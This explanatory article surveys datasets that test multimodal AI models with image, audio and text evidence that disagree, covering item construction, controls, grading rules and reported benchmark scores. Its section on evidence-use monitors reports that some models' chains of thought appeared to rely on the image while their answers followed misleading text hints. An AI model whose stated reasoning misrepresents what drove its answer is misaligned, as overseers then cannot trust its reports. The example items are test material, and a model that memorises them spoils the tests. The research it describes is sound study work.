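# Cross-modal conflict datasets: test items whose image, audio and text evidence disagree

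## What a cross-modal conflict item is

A cross-modal conflict item is a test question for an AI model that comes with pieces of evidence in different forms, such as a photograph and a written passage, that support different answers. These items test multimodal models, which accept images, sound or video as well as text. Each of these kinds of input is called a modality. The model's answer usually matches only one piece of evidence, so testers can see which one it followed. Such conflicts also occur outside tests. *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) describes a chest X-ray with no sign of pneumonia, accompanied by a text that wrongly describes the disease.

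Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, use a simpler example. The question is "What color is the sky?" The image shows a clear blue sky. In the passage that comes with it, the sky is overcast and gray. They write every item as a tuple, an ordered list with five parts:

(q, t, v, a_T, a_V), where a_T ≠ a_V

Here q is the question, t the text, v the image, a_T the answer that the text supports (gray) and a_V the answer that the image supports (blue). For sound, a recording replaces v. A three-way item adds a third source and has up to three competing answers.

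A model that answers "gray" is text-following on this item, and one that answers "blue" is image-following. These terms describe only the output, not its cause. Neither answer counts as correct in this scheme. Some datasets add a rule about which source the model should follow, but the tuple doesn't contain one.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, define conflict a little differently, by the model's own reading of each source. Let p_v(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y on the visual evidence, and p_t(y) the same for the text. A conflict exists when the most probable answers differ:

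argmax p_v(y) ≠ argmax p_t(y)

The definitions classify an item differently when a model misreads some of its evidence. If the image shows a blue sky, the text or audio describes it as gray, and the model sees gray, the item still contains a conflict, but the model has none to resolve.

### How a model takes in images and sound

Most multimodal models are built around a text model, which works on tokens (short pieces of text) and turns each one into a vector (a long list of numbers). *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to add images. A separately trained network, the encoder, converts the image into a series of vectors, and a small connector maps those vectors into the space the text model uses for its tokens. The image, passage and question then form one sequence, and the model combines them through attention,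 a mechanism that lets each position in the sequence draw on others.

Models process sound in much the same way. The model described in *OmniVinci* (2025), for example, samples the waveform 16,000 times a second, breaks it into short frames by frequency, runs the frames through an audio encoder and projects the result into the shared space.

A few newer models drop the encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B takes in raw 48-by-48-pixel squares and 40-millisecond slices of waveform, each through a single linear projection. Harwath and colleagues found that the first 12 of its 48 layers still behave much like an encoder, processing a picture or a recording in almost the same way whatever other input comes with it, and that the model combines the inputs in later layers.

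Neither design includes a record of which tokens an answer came from. Many models place marker tokens around an image to show where it begins and ends, and Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) tested how much these matter in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*. They gave 11 models mismatched images and captions and asked for the content of one or the other. In the three strong models they examined more closely, removing the markers hurt performance but didn't reduce it to chance, and swapping the markers didn't reverse the answers. Reports of image content held up well, while reports of caption content fell to around chance. Image tokens are so unlike text tokens that a simple classifier could tell them apart perfectly before the language model had done any processing. This difference is available to the model, but it doesn't show which source a particular answer depended on.

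Replacing a sound with a written description changes what a conflict item tests. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) did this in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* to include GPT-4o-mini, which has no native audio input. A companion audio model described each sound and GPT-4o-mini received the description, so a conflict between sound and text became a conflict between two texts. Al Nazi and colleagues rightly flag these results as not directly comparable with the rest.

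### The four conditions

A researcher can learn very little from one answer to a conflict item. If the model answers "gray", it may have followed the passage, or it may have been unable to make out the photograph. Most datasets therefore ask the same question in four conditions: image (or audio) alone, text alone, both in agreement, and both in conflict. Pan and colleagues report results in all four conditions for four open models.

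| What the model receives | Answer counted | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | LLaVA-OV | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | image-supported | 85.40% | 84.35% | 86.80% | 82.50% |
| Conflicting text alone | text-supported | 87.85% | 87.30% | 87.05% | 85.80% |
| Image and agreeing text | image-supported | 94.50% | 94.45% | 95.85% | 93.95% |
| Image and conflicting text | image-supported | 47.25% | 32.70% | 33.45% | 30.10% |
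| Image and conflicting text | text-supported | 42.20% | 55.25% | 54.55% | 56.75% |

The image-alone and text-alone runs are the single-source controls. Qwen3 answers 85% of the questions correctly from the image alone, so a failure to read images can't be the main reason its accuracy falls to 47% under conflict. The text-alone run checks whether the model can read the passage, and it also catches passages that don't support the answer their makers intended. The aligned item, in which both sources support the same answer, tests whether adding any second source lowers accuracy, either because the prompt gets longer or because the format is unfamiliar. All four models do better with an agreeing passage than with the image alone, so the disagreement itself is the most likely cause of the drop in the conflict rows.

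The two conflict rows don't add up to 100% because between 10% and 13% of the answers match neither source. Subtracting image-following from 100% would therefore overstate text-following.

These averages, even one of 85%, don't show which items a model can read. Pezeshkpour and colleagues check each item and count a preference only if the model answered the aligned version correctly. This filter is useful but fairly loose, because a model can answer an aligned item correctly from the text alone. If it then follows the text under conflict, it may still be doing so because it can't read the image. A stricter filter would require correct answers in both single-source controls.

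A fifth condition gives the model the question with no evidence at all. It is easy to run and shows whether the model can answer from the question alone, which the other four conditions do not. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) point out in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* that if "two" is the most frequent answer to "how many" questions in a dataset, a model can often be right without using the image. *Omni-Woodpecker* (2026), a method for correcting false statements by models that take video and sound, routinely includes this condition, testing the same model on the full input, the audio alone, the video alone and the bare question.

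### Three things that go by the name of conflict

In the sky item, two supplied sources disagree. Conflict datasets are about this kind of disagreement, which is easy to confuse with two other cases.

In a knowledge conflict, a supplied source contradicts what the model memorized in training. An example is a doctored photograph of a green sky, shown without a passage of text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) covers both this design and one in which several supplied pieces of evidence conflict with each other. When a single piece of evidence contradicted the model's knowledge, there was a weak but widespread preference for evidence presented as an image. When several conflicting pieces were presented together, that preference could reverse depending on their order. A preference measured in one design therefore does not reliably predict the preference in the other.

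The two kinds of clash can also occur in the same item without being obvious. A model's training may well favor "blue" as the color of the sky. In the sky item, its memory probably agrees with the photograph, so it could answer "blue" without using the photograph. Barua and colleagues measure this baseline by asking the question without either source and computing the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities, log P(a_T | q) / P(a_V | q). They acknowledge that they did not vary the memorized belief independently of the evidence.

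The other case that resembles a conflict is a single damaged source, such as a blurred photograph, a noisy recording, or a passage with some of its words replaced at random. Damage weakens the support for one answer without adding support for another. When Pan and colleagues blurred images in three steps, Qwen3's accuracy from the image alone fell from 85.40% to 65.10%. Damage and conflict are separate manipulations, but researchers often combine them to see how the strength of each source changes the outcome. A missing source is different from both. Al Nazi and colleagues note that a model may cope well when a channel is absent and still fail when that channel carries contradictory content.

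Barua and colleagues use "corruption" to mean blur or scrambled words, while Al Nazi and colleagues use it to mean, for example, replacing the sound of a dog with the sound of another object. The second kind is a conflict in the sense used here.

### Why a monitor can't be tested on agreement

An evidence-use monitor is a tool that reports which input a model's answer depended on. It might be a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, or it might work from the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, study monitors that read the reasoning text. They ask whether an outside reader can recover from it which modality influenced the answer. (Hua and colleagues' "source-modality monitoring"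 is something else: the model's own ability to keep track of where a piece of information came from.)

To check a monitor that reports which input a model's answer came from, we need to know the correct report for each test item. Ordinary aligned items, whose inputs agree, can't tell us this. For example, a model given a photograph of a blue sky and a passage about a blue sky will answer "blue". That answer could have come from the image, the text or both, so these items wouldn't expose a monitor that always reported "image".

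Removing one source and measuring the drop in accuracy partly solves the problem. Al Nazi and colleagues explain that this method misleads on ordinary clips because the picture, sound and text overlap but aren't equally informative. A large drop may only mean that the missing source carried more information. They built their items around objects and events that people recognize about equally well from each source alone. For the real recordings, recognition rates were 94.5% from video, 94.4% from text and 93.1% from audio.

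In a conflict item, the two sources lead to different answers, so the model's answer is evidence of which one it used. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues added misleading text hints to mathematics problems presented entirely as images. The hints consistently pulled answers toward the wrong option. Models trained to reason at length mentioned the hints more often than other models did, but some of their long chains of thought still appeared to rely on the image when the answer followed the hint. Aligned items could not have revealed this, because both sources lead to the same answer. Even on a conflict item, an answer that matches a source is limited evidence that the model used it, since the model might have given the same answer with that source removed. Turning a conflict item into a reliable label therefore takes further work.

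### Where the method comes from

Psychologists gave people conflicting sensory evidence long before anyone tested models this way. In *Vision and Touch*, Rock and Victor (1964) had people grasp an object while looking at it through a distorting lens, and concluded that vision was strongly dominant. In the size version of the experiment, people held a 25-millimeter square that looked about 16 millimeters wide. When they later picked a match by touch, their choices averaged 16.2 millimeters.

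Hershberger and Misceo (1996), in *Touch dominates haptic estimates of discordant visual-haptic size*, disputed the conclusion. They argued that those people might have ignored what they felt and matched the remembered look of the square. With 72 students and repeated trials, they found that touch dominated when people chose their match by touch and vision dominated when they chose by sight. They also reanalyzed a 1966 experiment by Klein, who had tested vision alone (V), touch alone (H) and the discordant combination (D), and had scored each person as (D − H) / (V − H). A score of 1 means that vision determined the estimate, and 0 means that touch did. Eighteen-year-olds averaged 0.14. The formula needs both single-source controls. Papers on whether models favor text contain similar disputes.

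In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Hearing lips and seeing voices*, McGurk and MacDonald (1976) dubbed the syllable "ba" onto film of a woman mouthing "ga", and adults reported hearing "da". They reported the syllables correctly when they heard the soundtrack alone or watched the undubbed film. Neither source supports "da". Similarly, when a model's answer to a conflict item matches none of the evidence, the conflict itself may have produced that answer.

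In AI, the closest precursor is FOIL, introduced by Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*. They replaced one noun in human-written captions with a related one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", to produce 297,268 pairs of correct and false captions. A system had to judge whether a caption was correct, find the wrong word and correct it. On the first task, where guessing gives 50%, a text-only "blind" model scored 55.62%, the best model with access to the images scored 64.14% and people scored 92.89%. FOIL differs from a conflict dataset because the image is correct by definition and the task is to find the caption's error, so it doesn't test which source a system relies on. A later benchmark, VALSE, extended the false captions from nouns to counting, spatial relations, actions and other phenomena.

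The datasets of 2025 and 2026 keep the small, controlled edit but change the task. Pezeshkpour and colleagues start with a picture and a text that agree, change the text so that it leads to a different answer, and then ask the question. Al Nazi and colleagues extend the idea to video, audio and text, with 4,080 items covering every combination of replaced and intact sources. *C³PO* (2026) has a category of counterfactual conflicts across video, audio, images and text. *Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,000 three-way items to separate the channel that evidence arrives through from the form it takes, which earlier designs had conflated. A photograph of a dog and the claim "this is a dog" are different forms of evidence. The sky item has the same problem as those earlier designs. Its passage states the answer outright while its photograph needs interpreting, so a model that answers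 "gray" may be favoring direct statements as much as text.

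## How contradictory pairs are made and checked

Dataset makers create almost every conflict item by taking a photograph, clip or web page whose parts agree and changing one part. The unchanged original serves as the matching aligned item, and the makers know both answers in advance. Most problems come from the change, which can leave the old answer partly true, make the text sound strange or leave a trace in the sound file. Any of these can make a model's answer misleading.

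### Changing one word in a caption

*CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) starts from COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs with captions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, replaces one object or attribute in a caption. If a caption read "A green teapot on a table next to two cups," for example, the model might change "green" to "yellow". It records both words, then writes a question, "What color is the teapot?", and three short answers: green for the image, yellow for the text, and a distractor such as white, which neither caption supports.

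The instructions rule out changes that people could argue about, such as "small" to "large", and two-state pairs such as open and closed. Popordanoska and colleagues edit the caption rather than the picture because edited pictures often look unrealistic.

Simple text matching then confirms that the old caption contains the old word and the new caption contains the new one. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, checks that the two words aren't synonyms, that the question is about the changed word and that each answer is something visible. These checks cut about 30,000 raw items to about 15,000, which serve as training data. For the separate test set, a human annotator accepted or rejected each item, which left 655 object changes and 634 attribute changes.

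The filters seem to help, though the evidence is mixed. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, detected 76.86% of the test conflicts after training on the filtered items and 51.84% after training on the full 30,000. mPLUG-Owl-1 gained less (57.45% against 50.61%) and did worse on aligned items than with the unfiltered data.

None of the automatic steps uses the photograph, so neither the generator nor the filters can detect when a replacement word also fits the picture. The annotators rejected one such item, in which "cake" became "table" although the picture showed both. No one checked the training items this way, and even some of the published examples look doubtful. In one, pizza slices change from "wedges" to "squares" and the distractor is "rectangles", but every square is a rectangle. In another, a bedroom's "computer desk" becomes a "nightstand", but a bedroom can easily have both.

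In the multiple-choice test, the model sees the photograph and the edited caption. It chooses among the three answers and a fourth option, "Conflicting information – cannot answer", which counts as correct.

| Model | Reports the conflict | Image-following | Text-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.48% | 2.87% | 7.97% |
| GPT-5 | 86.78% | 1.09% | 10.71% |
| InstructBLIP-T5-xxl | 63.87% | 12.72% | 19.99% |
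| InternVL 1.5 | 16.71% | 25.49% | 52.40% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.56% | 69.57% | 12.26% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.81% | 81.45% | 12.83% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Among those that rarely reported the conflict, the newer ones mostly followed the image and several older ones leaned toward the text. InstructBLIP looks like the best open model on conflicting items, but it answers only 42.66% of aligned items correctly, so it probably reports many conflicts that aren't there. InternVL 1.5 shows the opposite pattern, answering 92.51% of aligned items correctly.

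The *CLASH* prompt instructs the model to choose the conflict option if the image and the description contradict each other. The scores therefore measure how well models find a contradiction when told to look for one, so Popordanoska and colleagues' description of the skill as spontaneous detection is too strong.

The same kind of edit works for speech: in ALME, an audio benchmark, the transcript differs from the recording in a single element.

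### Swapping the soundtrack

It is hard to change only part of a sound such as a dog's bark, so makers of audio-visual items usually replace the whole sound. Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) built MMA-Bench this way in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*. They started with the evaluation set of AudioSet, which has 20,371 YouTube clips of about ten seconds each, labelled with 527 kinds of sound. Many of these clips are unsuitable for a conflict test because, for example, an alarm rings off-screen or a clip labelled "violin" contains other instruments. The researchers merged and removed labels to leave 61 classes, and 3,518 clips remained.

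A multimodal model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, then answered four yes/no questions about each clip. For a cat clip, the first two questions were whether the cat was clearly visible with the sound removed and whether it was clearly audible with every frame black. The other two, one visual and one audio, used the full clip. The model answered yes to all four questions for 1,102 clips. Two researchers reviewed these independently and kept a clip only if both approved it, which left 658 clips in 49 categories.

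Each of the 658 clips then got one misaligned version, with the soundtrack of a different, randomly chosen sound event. For example, a church bell might swing to the sound of a barking dog. The video and the audio are both ordinary recordings, so neither should reveal the swap on its own, which is an advantage over edited captions. The model gets two questions about every clip, one about what it shows and one about what can be heard, so there is always a correct answer.

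| Model | Visual question, aligned | Visual question, swapped | Sound question, aligned | Sound question, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.90% | 95.28% | 60.37% | 24.95% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.88% | 83.73% | 57.39% | 14.58% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.68% | 58.72% | 46.60% | 25.16% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, fine-tuned | 94.68% | 94.37% | 88.14% | 79.79% |

The last column may reflect weak audio understanding rather than a preference for vision. The sound scores are already low when picture and sound agree, and Chen, Chakka and colleagues suspect that the models understand audio poorly. A single-source control supports their suspicion. With all the frames black, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B named the sound correctly in only 33.74% of cases, and it did better on the same question when it had the picture and no sound.

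Yet the same model had passed every one of these clips as clearly audible. The filter question names the sound ("Is the sound of a cat clearly audible?"), and agreeing that a sound is a cat is much easier than picking "cat" from a list. A filter should therefore use the same question as the test. The recordings themselves seem adequate, since the fine-tuned version of the model reached 82.52% from sound alone.

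Using a tested model as the filter is also a weakness, because it selects clips that suit that model. The filter may have helped Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the sound question with swapped audio, where it scores slightly above the two larger models despite trailing them in the first three columns.

### Planting contradictions in long videos

*AVID* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer material, YouTube videos from LongVALE, a collection whose makers had already checked that sound and picture agree. Software divides each video into stretches with a visible speaker, a voiceover or no speech. Gemini 3.1 Pro then selects the stretches suitable for a contradiction and assigns each one of eight kinds.

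Five tools carry out the plans, and all of them change only the sound:

- One moves the soundtrack forward or back by half a second to three seconds.
- Another separates speech from background noise and replaces the speech with a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice, which says something that contradicts the scene.
- A third changes the pitch and timbre of a voice, so that a man appears to speak with a woman's voice.
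- The fourth makes the sound fade or swell as if its source were moving, while the picture shows no such movement.
- The last replaces the background with unsuitable noise or music.

Human reviewers read the planner's proposals in batches of 50 and revised its instructions until fewer than three proposals in a batch were unreasonable. They also filtered the final plans. After the tools had run, they inspected the finished videos and removed weak or ambiguous ones. In a separate agreement study with three annotators, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was above 0.75 on every task.

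The resulting dataset has 11,200 videos that average almost four minutes in length. Of these, 8,400 contain a total of 39,361 planted contradictions. The dataset also includes a set of 78,722 short clips, half of them consistent.

The short clips are a better guide to how well models detect contradictions than the full videos, because half of the clips contain a contradiction, compared with three-quarters of the full videos. On the clips, where guessing gives 50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 69.7% correctly and Qwen3-Omni 52.6%. On the full videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% and Qwen3-Omni 75.3%, but a model that always reported a contradiction would score 75%. Video-SALMONN 2 72B, which rarely reports one, scored 25.0%.

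Models also had to locate each contradiction in time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's predicted intervals had an average overlap score of 26.2% with the true ones, compared with 36.1% for a version of Qwen3-Omni fine-tuned on AVID. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the other models not fine-tuned on AVID may be partly due to its role as planner, in which it chose contradictions that were sensible by its own assessment.

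A more serious worry is that some edits may be detectable by ear alone. The tool delays a soundtrack by inserting silence at the start and cutting off the end, and advances it by putting the silence at the end. A gap of up to three seconds can be heard without seeing the picture, as can a voice that fades to one-hundredth of its volume. Chen, Wang and colleagues criticize deepfake datasets for this kind of single-source clue. Running the AVID test on sound alone would show how much detection depends on the video.

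Many AVID contradictions don't create two competing answers to a question. A soundtrack that lags by a second doesn't support a different answer to an ordinary question about the scene, whereas a cooking lesson played over triathlon footage supports a different answer about what activity is going on. AVID mainly measures whether a model notices that something is wrong, and provides little evidence about which source the model would otherwise follow.

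### Starting from real product listings

*CrossCheck-Bench* (Tian, Si and colleagues, 2025) starts with 22,800 listings from shopping platforms. Software breaks each listing into small facts, 12.7 on average, each made up of an entity, a modality, an attribute and a value. One fact might be that a shoe's photograph shows a certain brand. This structure lets a program inject a contradiction into the listing.

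Templates produce the simple questions, GPT-4o drafts those that combine several skills, and experts write the hardest ones by hand, such as those about deceptive intent or broken rules. This gives 14,690 question-answer pairs in 15 tasks. The process took more than 450 hours of expert time.

Three reviewers checked 40% of the items for ambiguities and shortcuts, and flagged 12% for revision. If the other items are similar, roughly 1,000 of them have comparable faults, unless experts caught them in the general check of all questions.

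GPT-4.1 had the highest average of the 13 models at 76.8%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 76.2%. The best open model, InternVL3-78B, reached 71.5%. Tian and colleagues report a human average of 95.2%, but the human scores on the 15 tasks average 91.9%.

In their own results, GPT-4.1's average accuracy rises from 77.1% on the perception tasks to 85.2% on the integration tasks, then falls to 69.8% on the reasoning tasks. This contradicts their claim that accuracy falls steadily from perception to integration to reasoning. Reasoning is the hardest level, but comparing facts across sources is easier than some of the perception tasks it supposedly builds on. People show the same pattern (92.8%, 94.7% and 88.5%), so part of it comes from the particular tasks.

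### What a sound item needs

The teapot item is now a photograph of a green teapot, a caption that calls it yellow, and a question about its color. It has to pass several checks before anyone can use it to test whether a model follows the image or the caption.

The model must be able to interpret each source on its own. Given only the photograph of the teapot, it should answer "green", and given only the caption, "yellow". Otherwise, a "yellow" answer when it is shown both may only mean that it couldn't make out the teapot. MMA-Bench shows how easily items can fail this requirement even after two rounds of filtering.

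The two answers must be distinct. If the edit had changed "green" to "turquoise", both words might describe the same teapot. The distractor must also be clearly wrong. *CLASH* annotators rejected an item about a brown baseball field partly because the distractor was "red", and someone could reasonably call the field red.

The question must also suit both answers equally well. In another rejected item, the edit replaced a baby on a woman's lap with a dog, and the question was "What animal is the woman holding on her lap?" Most people would call only the dog an animal, so a model that answers "dog" may just be responding to the word "animal" in the question.

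An edited caption should differ from the original in exactly one fact. Suppose the language model that edits the caption changes the color and also turns "two cups" into "three cups". If the test model then answers "green", the color in the image, the wrong number of cups may have made it rely less on the caption. The color edit alone might have had a different effect.

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) deliberately mixes true and false claims in captions of scientific figures. About 70% of each caption stays correct, and the rest contains two or three false claims about secondary details, with wrong numbers 20% to 40% off the true values. This is probably closer to a careless real caption. The scoring handles each claim separately but excludes any claim that the model's description doesn't mention, so omitting a disputed detail doesn't lower the model's score. The method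 suits studies of overall resistance to bad captions but is less useful for finding out what changed a particular answer.

Swapping the soundtrack can't fully meet the one-fact rule either. Replacing a recording labelled "church bell" with one labelled "dog" also changes the room, distance and sound quality.

The edited text must be plausible on its own. If the caption had become "A furry teapot on a table next to two cups", a model could flag a likely error without using the picture. This inflates the score in a detection test. In a test of which source a model follows, it may make the model look less inclined toward text than it is, because this particular text is implausible.

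*PragMatch* (2026) tests whether models can separate meaningful clashes between picture and words from plain mismatches. The text contained much of the answer, and three of the four models in its image-removal test did better without the image. LLaVA-v1.6-7B got both items of a pair right 50.6% of the time with the image and 71.6% without it. Removing the image raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 38.3% to 55.3%.

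An image-blind run tests whether a model can identify false captions from the text alone. *HNC* (2026), a study of misleading captions, does this by replacing the image features with zeros and leaving the text unchanged. For the teapot dataset, a tester could show a model the original and edited captions without pictures and ask which are false. Accuracy well above chance would mean that the wording reveals which captions were edited.

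A subtler giveaway is that the original word describes a real photograph and so tends to be the more usual one. One *CLASH* item changes a red fire hydrant to a yellow one. A model may answer "red" because of the picture or just because hydrants are usually red. A mirror item, which swaps the two colors, helps separate these explanations. If the original item shows a green teapot with a caption that calls it yellow, the mirror shows a yellow teapot with a caption that calls it green. A model that answers "green" both times is relying on a learned association between teapots and green rather than on the photograph or the caption.

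Finally, the order of answers and sources should be balanced. If the image-supported answer always came first, a model that tends to choose option A would appear to follow the image, so *CLASH* assigns its options to letters at random. A model's preference between sources can also reverse when the same evidence is presented in a different order, so the caption should come before the photograph half the time.

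Shuffling the order of answers and sources across a whole dataset balances the averages, but explaining the result on a single item requires running that item in several orders. With three answers and two sources, the teapot item has 12 versions. If the model reads each source correctly on its own and then answers "yellow" in nearly all 12, "text-following" is a fair description of its behavior. If it answers "yellow" only when the caption comes last, the caption's position explains much of the result.

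### Planted and natural contradictions

Even an item that passes every check is artificial. Its caption is accurate except for one clearly wrong word, whereas a real mistaken caption may belong to a different photograph, be out of date, or contain several errors with a common cause. Real contradictions often come with hints about which source is wrong, such as a date or careless writing. The *CLASH* supplement acknowledges that synthetic contradictions may not capture the complexity of real misinformation.

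Starting from real material only partly answers this objection. CrossCheck-Bench uses genuine listings, but its contradictions are artificial. While preparing the data, Tian and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for disagreements between the modalities and corrected the pairs that didn't match. This step makes the starting facts reliable, but it would also remove any genuine contradictions it found, which are what the benchmark is meant to imitate.

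Some evidence suggests that results on one kind of contradiction don't carry over easily to another. Popordanoska and colleagues made 271 extra items in which the caption reverses a spatial relation, such as left and right. GPT-5 flagged 68.24% of these conflicts, compared with 86.78% in the main test. Its rate also varied within the main test, from 95.49% for colors to 75.70% for numbers. If the kind of contradiction makes this much difference, a score on planted contradictions is a poor estimate of performance on natural ones, because nobody has controlled the mixture of kinds.

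Some retrieval benchmarks use conflicts that people found on the web. These are more realistic than planted contradictions, but they rarely come with a matching version in which the sources agree, and it may be unclear how many facts differ or which source is right. Planted contradictions are better for establishing which source changed a particular answer, because their maker knows exactly what changed, but natural conflicts are needed to estimate how often a deployed model will be misled.

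### Sources that carry unequal information

Al Nazi and colleagues object that sources aren't equally informative, which applies to both natural and planted items. A video of a barking dog may show its breed, its size and the garden it stands in, while the soundtrack reveals little more than that there is a dog. A model that follows the video may therefore just be using the more informative source.

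Planting a contradiction doesn't make the sources equally clear. Even if both single-source controls succeed on the teapot item, the caption may still be the clearer evidence.

Al Nazi and colleagues choose objects that people recognize about equally well from each source. They also make sure the text identifies the object without stating the answer, so the model has to recognize a guitar, for example, and then recall how many strings it has. The wrong options are correct answers to the same question about other objects, which makes them all plausible.

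This is the most careful design among these datasets, though Al Nazi and colleagues concede that their written descriptions may still be richer than the other sources in ways that recognition rates don't measure. They also replace whole channels, which produces stark conflicts but no subtle ones.

A model may not recognize each source equally well even when people do. Two researchers confirmed that the target sound was clean and dominant in every original MMA-Bench clip, but Qwen2.5-Omni-7B could name only about a third of the sounds without the picture. Testers therefore have to use single-source runs to check whether each model recognizes the sources equally well. Even if it does, the evidence may differ in form, so Piao and colleagues match perceptual evidence with direct statements in their three-way items.

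## Deciding which source should prevail

Dataset makers need a rule about which source should prevail before they can mark a model's answer to a conflict item right or wrong. They use five main rules, and the same answer can be right under one and wrong under another.

In a made-up test item, a photograph shows five eggs in an open box, and the delivery note lists six. The question is "How many eggs are in the box?"

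### The rules and their weak points

The simplest rule is to name a source in the question. "How many eggs does the note list?" has one right answer, whatever the box contains, so nobody has to decide which source is accurate. Each item can also yield two questions, one about each source, which lets testers detect a bias toward either one. Some tests name the source in the instructions instead. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, for example, Billa (2026) tells models that a transcript may be wrong and that they should answer from what they hear. But people rarely ask this way. Someone unpacking a delivery wants to know how many eggs there are, and a model that can report each source on request may still rely on the wrong one when the question names neither.

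Other datasets start from an existing question about a picture, add misleading text and keep the old answer as the correct one. Popordanoska and colleagues point out that most visual question-answering benchmarks assume a single source of truth, usually the image. Keeping the old answer works well when the added text can't affect what is correct. For example, a false hint on a mathematics problem, like those Sánchez Villegas and colleagues used, doesn't change the solution. Keeping it is harder to defend for the eggs, because "five" was the right answer when the photograph was the only evidence, but the note might include an egg that the photograph hides. Also, because the added text is always treated as wrong, a model that ignored it would get a perfect score, and a preference for images would look like accuracy.

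Designers can also decide for each item which source is true. In one kind of *C³PO* item, a video shows what caused an event while the audio confidently gives a cause that isn't in the video, and the model has to ignore the audio. *When Image and Text Disagree* (Catapang, 2026) also assigns the true source item by item, for retrieved evidence. Because the true source can vary, a model can't succeed by always following the same one. Designers can also make both sources wrong, in which case the model should abstain. *CARGO-VL* (2026), a training method for such conflicts, aims to make models abstain more often on these items without refusing answerable ones.

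The truth may exist only in the designer's records. Suppose the designer decides that the egg photograph shows a different box, but nothing in the photograph or the note suggests this. "Six" is then the correct answer, but a model could give it only by luck. The *C³PO* item avoids this problem because the real cause is visible.

The people who run an application can decide in advance which source to trust. They often know things that the item doesn't contain, such as how reliable each source has been and how serious a mistake would be. Pan and colleagues give the examples of a medical scan that outranks patient metadata and a live camera view that outranks navigation instructions. But a fixed ranking gives the wrong result whenever the usually better source fails.

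*Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) includes a small example whose training data pairs images of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken ones. For the digits 1, 5 and 8, the researchers replaced 70% of the images with pictures of other digits. For 0, 6 and 7, they made the recordings unreliable. Always relying on the same source therefore fails for some digits. A classifier's confidence doesn't show which source is right either, because it can be high for a clear picture of the wrong digit.

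Finally, a dataset can favor no source and expect the model to report the disagreement. *CLASH* does this, and Piao and colleagues also treat acknowledging the conflict as the appropriate response in their three-way items. Popordanoska and colleagues justify the rule by calling both sources valid, but both can't be true, because a box can't hold exactly five eggs and exactly six. In their real-world example, a radiology report that mistakenly refers to the wrong patient, one source is wrong. A better justification is that the item gives no reason to trust one source over the other. Piao and colleagues argue this for their dataset, while accepting that in real life the right weighting may depend on signal quality, source reliability and the task.

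Testers who use this rule also need items whose sources agree, to catch false alarms. The answer format can affect how often a model reports a conflict. GPT-4.1 Mini reported one in 39.93% of the *CLASH* items when it wrote its own answers, about three times its rate in the multiple-choice test.

In a variant of this rule, no answer is correct, and researchers only count how often the model follows each source. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), a study of text and audio, treats an even split as unbiased. This is a weak standard for good judgment, because a model that picked a source at random would meet it. If half the items were about numbers, a model that always followed the text on those items and the audio on the rest would also meet it.

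### One answer under each rule

The table shows the grades that three answers to the egg question might get under each rule. The second column gives a decision the tester has to make before grading.

| Rule | Decision for this item | "Five" | "Six" | "The sources disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question names the source | Ask what the note lists | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| The original answer stands | The item began as a question about the photograph | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
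| The designer assigns the truth | The photograph shows a different box | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| The application designates a source | The warehouse trusts its camera | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| No source prevails, and the model should report this | Neither source is more reliable | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| No source prevails, and researchers only count | Neither answer is correct | Image-following | Text-following | Not counted |

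The answer "six" is correct in two rows, wrong in three, and neither in the last, though the model's behavior is the same in every row. A published accuracy score therefore depends partly on the rule for deciding which source prevails, and two datasets could rank the same models in opposite orders even if neither contains an error.

The most useful reply to a real customer might be "The note lists six, but I can see only five." It reports both sources accurately and tells the customer what to check. A forced choice between "five" and "six" excludes this reply, and a program that searches for one expected word could mark it right or wrong.

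### When following the text is reasonable

Several of these rules count following the text as an error, although people regularly trust text over their own eyes, often sensibly. Piao and colleagues draw on a distinction from philosophy, citing Thomas Reid and C. A. J. Coady among others. We use our senses for things we can observe directly, such as whether it is raining, but rely on testimony (what other people tell us) for knowledge that others have built up.

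A caption can come from someone who was there and supply facts that the picture usually can't, such as a person's name or the date. A model would be wrong to prefer its own guess from the person's face. But anyone with a clear photograph can check the color of a teapot. *CLASH* asks about visible objects and attributes, so following the text is harder to justify there. For the eggs, the photograph is better evidence if it shows the whole inside of the box, but if the lid covers the back row, the person who packed the box probably knows better.

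People who add a caption or transcript to a question usually mean it to help, so a model trained to be cooperative has some reason to treat it as helpful. *DEAF* (2026), a benchmark for models that process sound, suggests a related explanation for its results, that models that follow instructions more closely may also be more easily misled by false text in the prompt, but it doesn't test this directly.

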